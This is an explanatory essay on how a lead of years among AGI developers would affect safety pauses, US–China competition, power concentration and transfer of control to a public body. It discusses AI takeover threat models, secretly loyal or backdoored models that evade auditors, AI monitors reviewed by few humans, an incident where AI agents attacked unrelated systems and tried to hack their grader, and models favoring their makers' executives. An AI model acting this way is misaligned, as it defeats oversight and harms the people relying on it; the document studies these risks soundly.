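# How a lead of several years over rival AGI developers would affect safety, bargaining and the transfer of control to a public body

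## What a lead is, and what it would mean for control to change hands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and people who worry about the outcome disagree about whether one company should get there well before the rest. A developer several years ahead would have time to slow down and check its work. It might also be able to dictate terms to everyone else, including governments. Some hope it would use the time to hand control of its systems to a public body. Nobody has a lead like that today, and the gaps that researchers measured in 2026 were a matter of months.

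### The developers in December 2026

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes it as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers with more varied origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan entered the field in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the start-up Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also have model families.

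The strongest public models are American, but the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them, are Chinese. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led a general index of capability and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi.

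Rankings of this kind cover only released models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The dates of an earlier model fit this account. Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), points out that Anthropic's own employees had had a model of that name since February 24, though the two versions may not have been identical. Outsiders therefore see the most capable models weeks or months after the companies have them.

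### Two kinds of gap

The leader is the developer with the most capable system, and a follower is any developer behind it. A lead is the leader's distance from the nearest follower, usually given in months or years. It can be measured in two ways, which can give quite different answers. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. People who quote a gap usually mean the backward-looking one, as scaling01 notes, because it rests on past results. The forward-looking gap is a forecast and depends on assumptions about chips, talent and much else.

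A made-up example shows how much the two gaps can differ. Suppose the leader's capability score rises by 7 points a month, while the follower, with less computing power, gains 4. The leader is 56 points ahead. It passed the follower's present score 56 ÷ 7 = 8 months ago, which is the backward-looking gap. The follower needs 56 ÷ 4 = 14 months to reach the leader's present score, which is the forward-looking gap. At steady speeds, the ratio between the gaps equals the ratio between the speeds. After another year at these speeds, the leader is 92 points ahead, and the gaps have grown to about 13 and 23 months.

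The difference matters most to a developer that wants to use its lead to slow or pause capability work and do safety work while it is still ahead. The leader in the example could stop for fourteen months before the follower drew level, provided the follower did not speed up. The backward-looking gap is a poor guide to this, and becomes a worse one during the pause. If the leader stops for seven months, the follower gains 28 points and is then seven months from drawing level. But the leader first reached the follower's new score eleven months earlier, four months before the pause began. By the backward-looking measure, the lead has grown from eight months to eleven, and it would keep growing until the follower caught up.

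A follower can match or exceed the leader's speed. It can take shortcuts because the leader has already found which directions work. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. If the follower gains ground this way, its forward-looking gap is shorter than its backward-looking one.

Both definitions also simplify by treating capability as a single quantity. A developer can be further ahead in some skills than in others, so whether it is safely ahead depends on the skill. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was level with the best American public model at writing kernels, the small programs that make chips run AI computations efficiently, but scaling01 found that it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a test of advanced mathematics. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that open-weight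 models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking and related skills, about twice the gap that Raschka reported for general capability.

In any skill, a lead of years would differ from the present gaps in kind as well as length. One common measure of capability is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer eight months ahead would have models that handle tasks four times as long as its rival's models can, and a developer two years ahead would have models that handle tasks 64 times as long, though nobody knows whether the rate will hold.

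### Companies and countries

Much public discussion of AI leads is about the United States and China, but a country can have a long lead even when no company is far ahead of its rivals. The research group Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. The leading American company can still be less than seven months ahead of its nearest rival, because that rival is usually another American company.

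A country's lead can also depend on a single company. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it scored 55 on one widely used index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. By that measure, Anthropic alone held the American lead over China at that moment. The closest Chinese rival also keeps changing. Gul suggests that there may never be one Chinese company that beats the American laboratories at everything, and that different firms may overtake them at different things. A lead over China is then a lead over whichever of several dozen firms is doing best, so one firm's bad year does little to lengthen it.

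The best-known call for a longer lead concerns countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that tighter limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation could secure the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. The argument rests mainly on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, Chinese developers are in roughly the position of the slower follower in the example above, and the forward-looking gap could be a good deal longer than the backward-looking one. Ahmed's reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) similarly gave a possible gap of up to nine months. Anthropic competes with the firms that the export limits would hold back, which is a reason to read its case with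 some care.

Even a secure national lead of two years would not let any one American company pause for two years without being overtaken. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI or Google could pass it within months. A law that slowed all three together would let them use the national lead, but American law does not reach Moonshot or DeepSeek. A company's lead is easy to confuse with a national lead, and arguments about what a leader could do without falling behind often depend on which one is meant.

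### Automated AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of building better AI systems, and this automated AI research could speed up progress a great deal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power. The evaluation group METR had extensive access when it studied AI's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic, but outsiders can check little of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

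When AI speeds up research, a developer's lead can grow in capability without growing in months. Suppose two developers are on the same path, six months apart, and AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level of capability. In the six months between the leader reaching that level and the follower reaching it, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in twelve. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has doubled. The lead grows in months only if the follower travels the path more slowly. Anthropic expects this to happen to developers with fewer chips, because research by AI itself uses computing power, and a developer with more of it can run more experiments and find more improvements.

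Delays also matter more at the doubled speed. A leader that pauses for three months gives up as much ground as it used to lose in six. If a government took a year to pass a law, models would by then have advanced as much as they used to in two years. The most far-reaching worry is a loop in which each generation of AI builds the next with little human involvement. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid such a loop unless people oversee it, given how uncertain alignment still is.

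### What would have to move

A transfer of control happens when final authority over the most capable AI systems passes from their developer to a public body. Control has changed hands only if the public body's decision stands when the two disagree. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. This oversight may be valuable, but it does not transfer control, because the company still decides what to build and run.

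At least four things would have to come under that authority. The first is the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. They are easy to move. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single hard drive. But a developer that hands over a copy still has the original, so control passes to the public body only if it holds the only copies or controls all use of them. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, because anyone may already have a copy.

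Unlike model weights, a data center can't be copied. A public body that held the weights but not the chips could not run the model at scale or train its successor. American laboratories also depend on chips and data centers that other companies own, and Google both supplies chips to other laboratories and competes with them. A transfer of control would probably have to bind those suppliers as well as the developer.

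Much of a laboratory's knowledge about training and containing its models is in its employees' heads, and they can resign. If enough of them left for a rival, the public body might have a model that it could run but not improve or repair, and the rival might reach the frontier sooner.

The last part is authority over the model's instructions, which means deciding what it should do and refuse, whose orders it follows, and when anyone may retrain it. This authority has to cover use inside the laboratory. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and an Anthropic spokesperson commented that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A public body with only a veto over product launches would have no say over a model that the developer used every day for its own research but never launched.

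How much must be transferred to the public body also depends on the kind of lead. If one company is years ahead, a body that takes over that company's systems controls the most advanced AI. If three companies are within months of one another, the body would need authority over all three, because if it took over only one, the other two would soon overtake it under private control. The body would also have to be legitimate, meaning lawful, accountable to the people it affects and open to challenge by them.

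A handoff to AI, which is easy to confuse with a transfer to a public body, means letting AI systems take over safety research and decisions from people. A company could do this without involving a public body, and a public body could take control while keeping people in charge of every important decision. The danger is that a handoff happens first. If AI already does most of the research and the staff can no longer follow it, a government might acquire the weights, the chips and the legal authority and still have little say over what happens next. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them successfully, in which case the developer might have no control left to transfer.

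People who have thought about a long lead hold roughly four views of it. Some want one careful developer to get far ahead and stay there, so that it has time for safety work. Others think a developer with that much power is dangerous whatever its intentions. A third group would rather see pacing, in which the leading developers all hold progress to a speed that safety work can match. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026, and that Kaplan answered with data from Anthropic, are a step in that direction. A fourth group thinks rivals will catch up too soon for any of this to matter. These groups disagree about whether being ahead makes a developer more careful, whether anyone could tell how long its lead was, what it could demand of rivals and governments, and whether a public body could be ready to take control before the lead ran out.

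## The case for one careful developer staying far ahead

A developer that is level with its rivals can't slow down for long, because one of them will soon build the same system with less checking. A developer two years ahead could stop training new models for a year, study the ones it already has, and still be in front when it started again. It could do this without a treaty or its competitors' agreement, which is a large part of the appeal for people who doubt that governments will act in time.

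The leader could also study the most capable systems before anyone else, and some dangerous behavior may appear only in those systems. If it learned how to make them safe, it could publish its methods before any follower had a system that needed them. A laboratory a year behind the frontier can't do this, however careful it is.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on competition with authoritarian states over superintelligence, argues bluntly that every month of lead matters for safety, and that the greatest danger is a close race in which each side drops its precautions for fear of losing. But backing a front-runner has been unpopular even among people who worry about AI. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four kinds of helpful work, and notes that its audience often assumes such projects do more harm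 than good.

### How much risk the time might remove

Greenblatt (2025) quantifies the value of time in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, an Alignment Forum post about AI takeover. In a takeover, AI systems with goals that nobody intended seize power from people. He describes five plans (the title leaves out Plan E), each suited to a different level of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do about the danger.

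Plan A needs strong international cooperation. Governments would keep AI capabilities growing slowly and under control, and invest heavily in safety, for about ten years. Plan B needs only the United States government, which would secure a lead of one to three years and use it for concentrated safety work.

Plan C is closest to the idea of a careful front-runner. The leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, and aims for a quick handoff to AI, even a "janky" one. Under Plan D, the company is barely interested in this work. A small team inside it, with limited computing power, tries to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, almost nobody is working on the problem, and the best use of effort is to build political will.

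The risk estimates range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Charbel Raphael, a commenter on the forum, listed the figures in between and a probability for each scenario.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments together | About 10 years | 7% | 5% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 13% | 10% |
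| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | 20% | 25% |
| D | A small team in a company | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% | 15% |

Weighting each risk by the chance of its scenario gives a total risk of about 38%, more than half of it from Plan D. This helps explain why Greenblatt wants most effort to go into Plans C and D, and why he emphasizes the staff and leaders of AI companies so strongly.

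Moving from Plan D to Plan C, which adds the first few months of lead, cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, the largest drop between neighboring plans except the one from Plan E to Plan D. Plan B adds a year or two and cuts the risk by 7 more points, and the remaining years of Plan A cut it by another 6. If these figures are roughly right, a lead of several years is better than a lead of six months, but the first six months provide most of the benefit.

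It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to time, because the company in Plan C has both more months than the company in Plan D and leaders who want to use them. A company two years ahead whose leaders did not want to slow down would be in much the same position as the company in Plan D, though with more money. None of the five plans has a company that gets years ahead by its own efforts, since the lead in Plan C is at most nine months and the longer lead in Plan B comes from the government. For a company with a two-year lead and leaders willing to slow down, a figure between 13% and 20% seems a fair guess. All of these numbers are one researcher's judgments, not based on experiments.

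Others think a year or two would achieve less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with help from AI systems, are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (make it pursue the goals people intend). The American lead over China is far too short for that, so he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Greenblatt's ten-year plan also depends on cooperation between countries. The disagreement is mostly about how much a shorter lead would help if cooperation fails.

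### What the time would be for

Slowing down is useful only if there is something to do in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and researchers could learn little from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He now thinks that slowing down makes sense. In a recent incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Researchers can now study failures like this directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it well.

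Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes some of the work involved. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the model's published principles. It also plans to examine its models' tendencies, partly by looking at their internal workings, and to fund unconventional research into security against the best-equipped attackers. The security work also protects the lead itself, because a rival that steals the weights can erase a two-year lead in an afternoon.

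Much of this work needs people to find a problem, try a remedy and wait to see whether it still works in the next model. Money can't shorten all of this process, but AI systems that do research could shorten some of it, which affects when a leader should use its extra time.

A published plan describes an imaginary company called Magma, a responsible developer whose only aim is to reduce the risk of a takeover by AI or by a group of people. At first, Magma builds more capable models about as fast as it can and accepts safety measures only if they slow it by less than about 5%. The reasoning is that present models are not yet very dangerous, and that Magma will need to be at the frontier later, when slowing down does more good. Magma considers slowing once AI has made its research roughly three times as fast, a threshold the plan's author admits is fairly arbitrary.

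Until then Magma spends most of its safety budget on preparation. It warns the world about the risks, gets ready to use AI for safety research, and builds security that it could not put together quickly. Getting ready to use AI could matter a great deal, because eight months of safety research at ten times the speed would produce more than six years of progress at the old speed. A month of lead is therefore worth much more late in the process than early on, provided the researchers can trust the AI's work.

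After that point the plan has three possible endings. Magma might build AI researchers at least as capable and trustworthy as its own staff, and leave the rest of the work to them. It might join a long pause agreed with other developers, which is the author's preferred outcome. If neither happens, it could slow down alone and let others overtake it, which would at least show that it meant its warnings. None of these endings transfers control to a public body, although a long pause could give a government time to prepare.

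Magma could slow down without stopping work altogether. A developer with far more computing power than its nearest rival could devote as much to capabilities as the rival does and put the rest into safety. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power over China at about nine to one, so in principle American developers could match China with a ninth of their chips. But no American company has an advantage like that over its American rivals. And if AI is already doing the research at great speed, cutting the computing power for capabilities to a ninth may gain less calendar time than it seems to.

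### Anthropic's case for a lead over China

Anthropic's May 2026 paper applies the argument to countries. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be capable of transforming economies and armies. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be well ahead of China by then.

In the favorable scenario, Washington has acted on chips and distillation, and American models have the 12-to-24-month lead the company wants, with the gap still growing. China does not have the equivalent of the 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for the most capable systems, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the unfavorable scenario, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, while cheap Chinese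 models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centers win customers across much of the world.

The paper is mostly about national power, but it also makes an argument about safety. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to release models sooner and skip prudent testing. Governments might hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind. Amodei made a similar point in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, when asked how someone who had warned about racing could support export controls. He saw no conflict, because his worry was an evenly matched race between the United States and China.

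The paper's evidence doesn't fully support this claim. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These large differences are a good reason to worry about a Chinese laboratory taking the lead. But they compare developers in two countries at one point in time, so they can't show that a developer tests less when a rival gets closer.

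Ordinary safety testing may also set a developer back too little for the length of its lead to matter much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would set the United States back perhaps 1% or 2% in the race. A developer could accept that setback even with a rival a month behind. A long lead would then be necessary only for precautions that cause long delays, such as leaving a finished model unused for a year.

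A national lead would also leave developers under pressure from domestic rivals. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, several American laboratories share the frontier, and nothing in the paper suggests that any of them would be far ahead of the others. Someone who wants one careful developer to have a large lead would have to extend the paper's case considerably.

Anthropic also argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in capability. The early evidence is mixed. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's reply was hostile, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Yet that same month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United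 States led by only months at the time, so that much cooperation can't have required a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic has a commercial interest not only in the export limits but also in its requests for penalties for copying its models and for government help in selling American AI abroad, both of which would probably help its sales. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and some people with nothing to sell agree with it. But none of the three policy areas Anthropic sets out would require an American developer to slow down once the lead was secure.

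### Whether the leader would use the time

A lead helps with safety only if the developer gives some of it up. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, American laboratories are still releasing much stronger models in 2028 and their lead is still growing, which suggests that none of them is giving up much of that lead for safety.

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only if the company has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The bar for "highly capable" is high. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the automation of AI research has plausibly helped to double the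 rate of progress.

This promise might never take effect while rivals are only months apart and keep their best models private. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. A lead of several years would make the evidence much clearer, so the promise suits that hypothetical case better than the present one. Even then, the company would be judging its own lead, and the policy gives no figure for how large a "significant" lead is. The duty to delay also ends when Anthropic stops believing it has such a lead, even if it has not contained the risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

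An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who pushed for the change points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but accepts responsibility for having given the impression of a firmer promise.

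The argument against pausing alone is fairly strong for a company a few months ahead, but it would lose most of its force if the lead were years. The episode does show that a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise before ever having to keep it, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

AI's potential benefits, as well as fear of rivals, give a developer reason to keep going. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes that will find a year's delay very hard to justify while the models seem to be behaving well. The Magma plan has the careful developer race at nearly full speed until quite late, so until then the developer will look to outsiders much like one that never plans to slow down.

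In reply, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, that record is better evidence than a promise, though the claim comes from the company's own chief executive and concerns a lead of months. Giving up a two-year lead would be a much bigger sacrifice.

Another question is which developer is the careful one. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI to start a company they expected to be more careful, and OpenAI had itself begun as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Amodei argues that a careful company raises standards elsewhere because rivals copy the practices that attract good staff and customers. He thinks this effect is strongest when the careful company leads, but he also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which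 he calls "a real tension".

The tension gets worse when several companies reason this way. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each believe the world is safer with them in front, each has a moral reason to speed up as well as a commercial one, which produces the close race they all say they fear. At most one of them can be the most careful, and outsiders can't tell which from how sincere each company is. They would need evidence they could check, such as whether a developer had delayed a profitable model over a safety problem, or whether it would accept a careful rival taking the lead. Anthropic's plan to have outside evaluators work inside the company could supply some of that evidence, which would be most useful early on, while other developers and governments could still respond to bad news.

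## The case that a developer far ahead is itself a danger

A developer with a long enough lead to pause for two years could use that time for other things. Nobody else would have systems as capable, so nobody would be well placed to stop it. People who worry about this point out that the developer's good behavior would depend on its own choices, and that the people who make those choices can be replaced or change their minds. This concern applies even if the developer is currently careful and honest.

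In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note from Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI, whether run by a company or a government, could in effect become a world government without anyone having planned it. They claim only that the possibility is worth taking seriously.

### From a head start to a world government

The argument assumes that alignment works, so that AGI does what somebody wants. The project then has to decide whom its AI obeys. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the power to change the AI's written principles and the final say wherever they are unclear. The board would then control the project's current systems and any it builds later.

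The next premise is that if AI that does AI research improves fast enough, a process called an intelligence explosion, AGI will soon lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The project would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine such a project automating 99% of the economy, building an army very quickly and disarming other powers without bloodshed. It might use sabotage, persuasion or force to keep anyone else from building superintelligence. They describe all this as speculative.

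The remaining premise is that nobody else acts in time. If so, at some point the project decides what happens next in the world. It would be free to keep that power or to give it back, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders.

The premise about obedience is hard to deny. Anthropic argues that the country where the most advanced AI is built helps determine "whose interests it ultimately serves", and the same should be true of the company that builds it. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not favor the company's interests when it helps users, but Anthropic can rewrite those principles. Some AI systems may already be biased toward their developers without anyone having ordered it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some systems play down controversies about their own makers in particular.

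MacAskill and Hadshar expect a private company's AGI to follow either the chief executive or the company's governance rules. They think the first would probably lead to autocracy. Even under the governance rules, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. If the rules held, the company's largest shareholders would have the power. Their expectation would be wrong if someone outside the company controlled the AI's principles, or if the AI refused to help anybody seize power, including its makers. It would also be wrong if alignment failed, but then the AI itself might be in charge.

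The case depends mostly on its premise about speed. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. They also report that the companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors without people by 2027 or 2028, and that an early advantage could then compound into "a durable lead in AI itself".

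But AI could do all of the research without making it enormously faster. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than it does today. If computing power is that important, adding millions of AI researchers may speed up research much less than one would expect. New inventions also have to be procured and manufactured. And some military advantages may be impossible to gain at any level of intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If so, a project far ahead of everyone in AI might still be unable to disarm Russia.

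A long lead makes speed less important, though. A developer three months ahead would have to get from AGI to overwhelming power in about three months, before a follower started down the same path, while a developer three years ahead would have about three years. So even someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion has a reason to worry about a lead of years. The advantage might also be economic before it was military. RAND has studied whether an early lead in AGI would shrink as rivals invested and imitated, as leads in earlier technologies tended to, or would let the leader entrench itself permanently.

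### Who could step in

If a project depends on others for its chips, electricity and data centers, those suppliers have a way to stop it. Taiwan, for example, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But an embargo on new chips would leave the old ones running, and if better software alone were driving progress, the project might not need new ones for some time. The owners of its data centers could act faster if they knew they had a reason to.

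A leading company's own government is probably the strongest check on it. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its government starts with far more military force, can monitor the company and can take it over. Governments can act abruptly. The investment firm Madrona's *Frontier No More?* reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models "went dark" on June 12, 2026, under a government export order.

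Those were well-known models with paying customers, however. Officials would have to know that a company was making rapid progress in private before they could step in. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies disclose only voluntarily and sporadically how much of their research they have handed to AI, and that each company uses its own measures.

A government that took over the leading project would stop the company from becoming a world government, but it would hold the same advantage, with no stronger authority above it. To get access to the weights, other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts needed for chipmaking. Such threats work only while those countries can still hurt the leading one. This is one reason MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer several democracies to share control of the project.

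### Taking power in one country

Someone could do a great deal of harm with a lead much too small to allow world domination. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power in a country. People who attempt this have always needed soldiers to take buildings, officials to carry out decrees and engineers to keep the power on. Any of these people can refuse or warn others, and an attempt can collapse if enough of them do. If AI does their jobs, whoever is seizing power no longer needs people who could refuse.

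Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three routes to a coup. Governments or companies might build AI workforces that openly obey their leaders. Insiders might make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves. Or a few people might have exclusive use of AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. A developer with a long lead would have that kind of exclusive use unless it chose to share its AI.

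Hidden loyalties have since become a separate research topic. Kwon, Lamerton, Draganov and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

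Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that secretly loyal AI models can differ in when they act and what they do. A model might act only when it sees a specific trigger, or it might judge for itself when to act. It might take one planned action, or choose whatever would help most. A simple example is a model that leaks a file when it sees a code word. At the other extreme, a model could resemble a very capable human conspirator with millions of copies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses most concern about models that are flexible in at least one of these respects, because companies may soon deploy AI throughout the economy and society.

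There is evidence for parts of this danger. Kwon and colleagues report that simple secret loyalties can already be trained into open-weight models, and that these can escape auditors who can only question the model. They also mention a frontier model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, and auditors found it only when they had the model's weights and training data. Outside auditors don't usually have these, so the people best placed to find a secret loyalty work for the developer, and so would anyone who had planted it.

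Few people inside the company may be checking what its AI systems do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors are themselves AI systems, so an insider with enough access might be able to compromise them too.

People who work with a disloyal AI might not notice anything wrong. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favor one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. Models may also take sides without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models with no such instructions recommended investments for a fictional company. The models tended to favor the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to. Slanted investment advice is far less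 serious than helping with a coup, but an organization that replaced its staff with such models would probably hear fewer objections.

### Rivals as a check on the leader

Having several developers does not obviously make a seizure of power less likely. MacAskill and Hadshar offer a very simple model of a project that several democracies control together. It assumes a 20% chance that any one country's leader has authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would all have to agree before anyone could turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all four would agree is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2%.

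Four rival companies, each with its own AI, are in a different position, because any one of them can try alone. If each has the same 20% chance of a dangerous leader, the chance that at least one of the four does is about 59%. So there may be more attempts with four companies than with one, and the rivals make everyone safer only if they can stop whoever tries. (Both calculations treat the leaders' characters as independent, which is generous, since the same kind of person may tend to rise to the top of all four.)

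Rivals' ability to stop the leading developer from seizing power depends heavily on the length of its lead. At the doubling rate that scaling01 estimated, a rival three months behind has models that can complete tasks about 60% as long as the leader's models can. Those models could probably help recognize an unusual cyberattack, search the leader's products for hidden loyalties and give a threatened government some defense. A rival two years behind might not understand the attempt until it was over.

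A developer with no close competitor can also keep its best systems to itself. Davidson and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a developer with close competitors has to sell its best systems to keep up, which gives the rest of the world nearly the same capabilities. They suggest limiting the size of any lead, for example by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

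Even close rivals are an imperfect check. They can't inspect models the leader hasn't released, and their warnings may sound like commercial complaints. American officials might dismiss an accusation from DeepSeek even if it were true. If there is an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could leave everyone else helpless.

### The danger of a close race

Keeping rivals close may lead developers to neglect safety because they fear losing. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China could end in either country being overtaken, in war, or in people losing control of AI altogether. Each additional developer also raises the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single dominant project, concedes that spreading development out may make it harder to maintain high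 safety standards.

The trade-off is sharpest for people who expect one system to dominate no matter what anyone does. As *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) explains, alignment then has to succeed on the first attempt, and it doesn't help if only the second-place developer knew how to do it. On that view, it matters enormously that a careful developer wins, and rivals mostly add pressure.

Rendall and colleagues' argument gives little support for seeking a long lead, though. They note that states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed country over AI that still looked harmless, but think an attack more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. A leader could therefore provoke a war without intending to use its power against anyone.

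To settle the disagreement, the two sides would have to estimate how much a long lead lowers the risk of AI takeover and how much it raises the risk that people seize power, and decide how bad each outcome would be. Greenblatt estimated that a few months' lead, used for safety, would lower takeover risk by 25 percentage points. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover should accept a considerable increase in the risk of dictatorship in exchange. If they think an AI takeover would be twice as bad, they should accept twice the increase.

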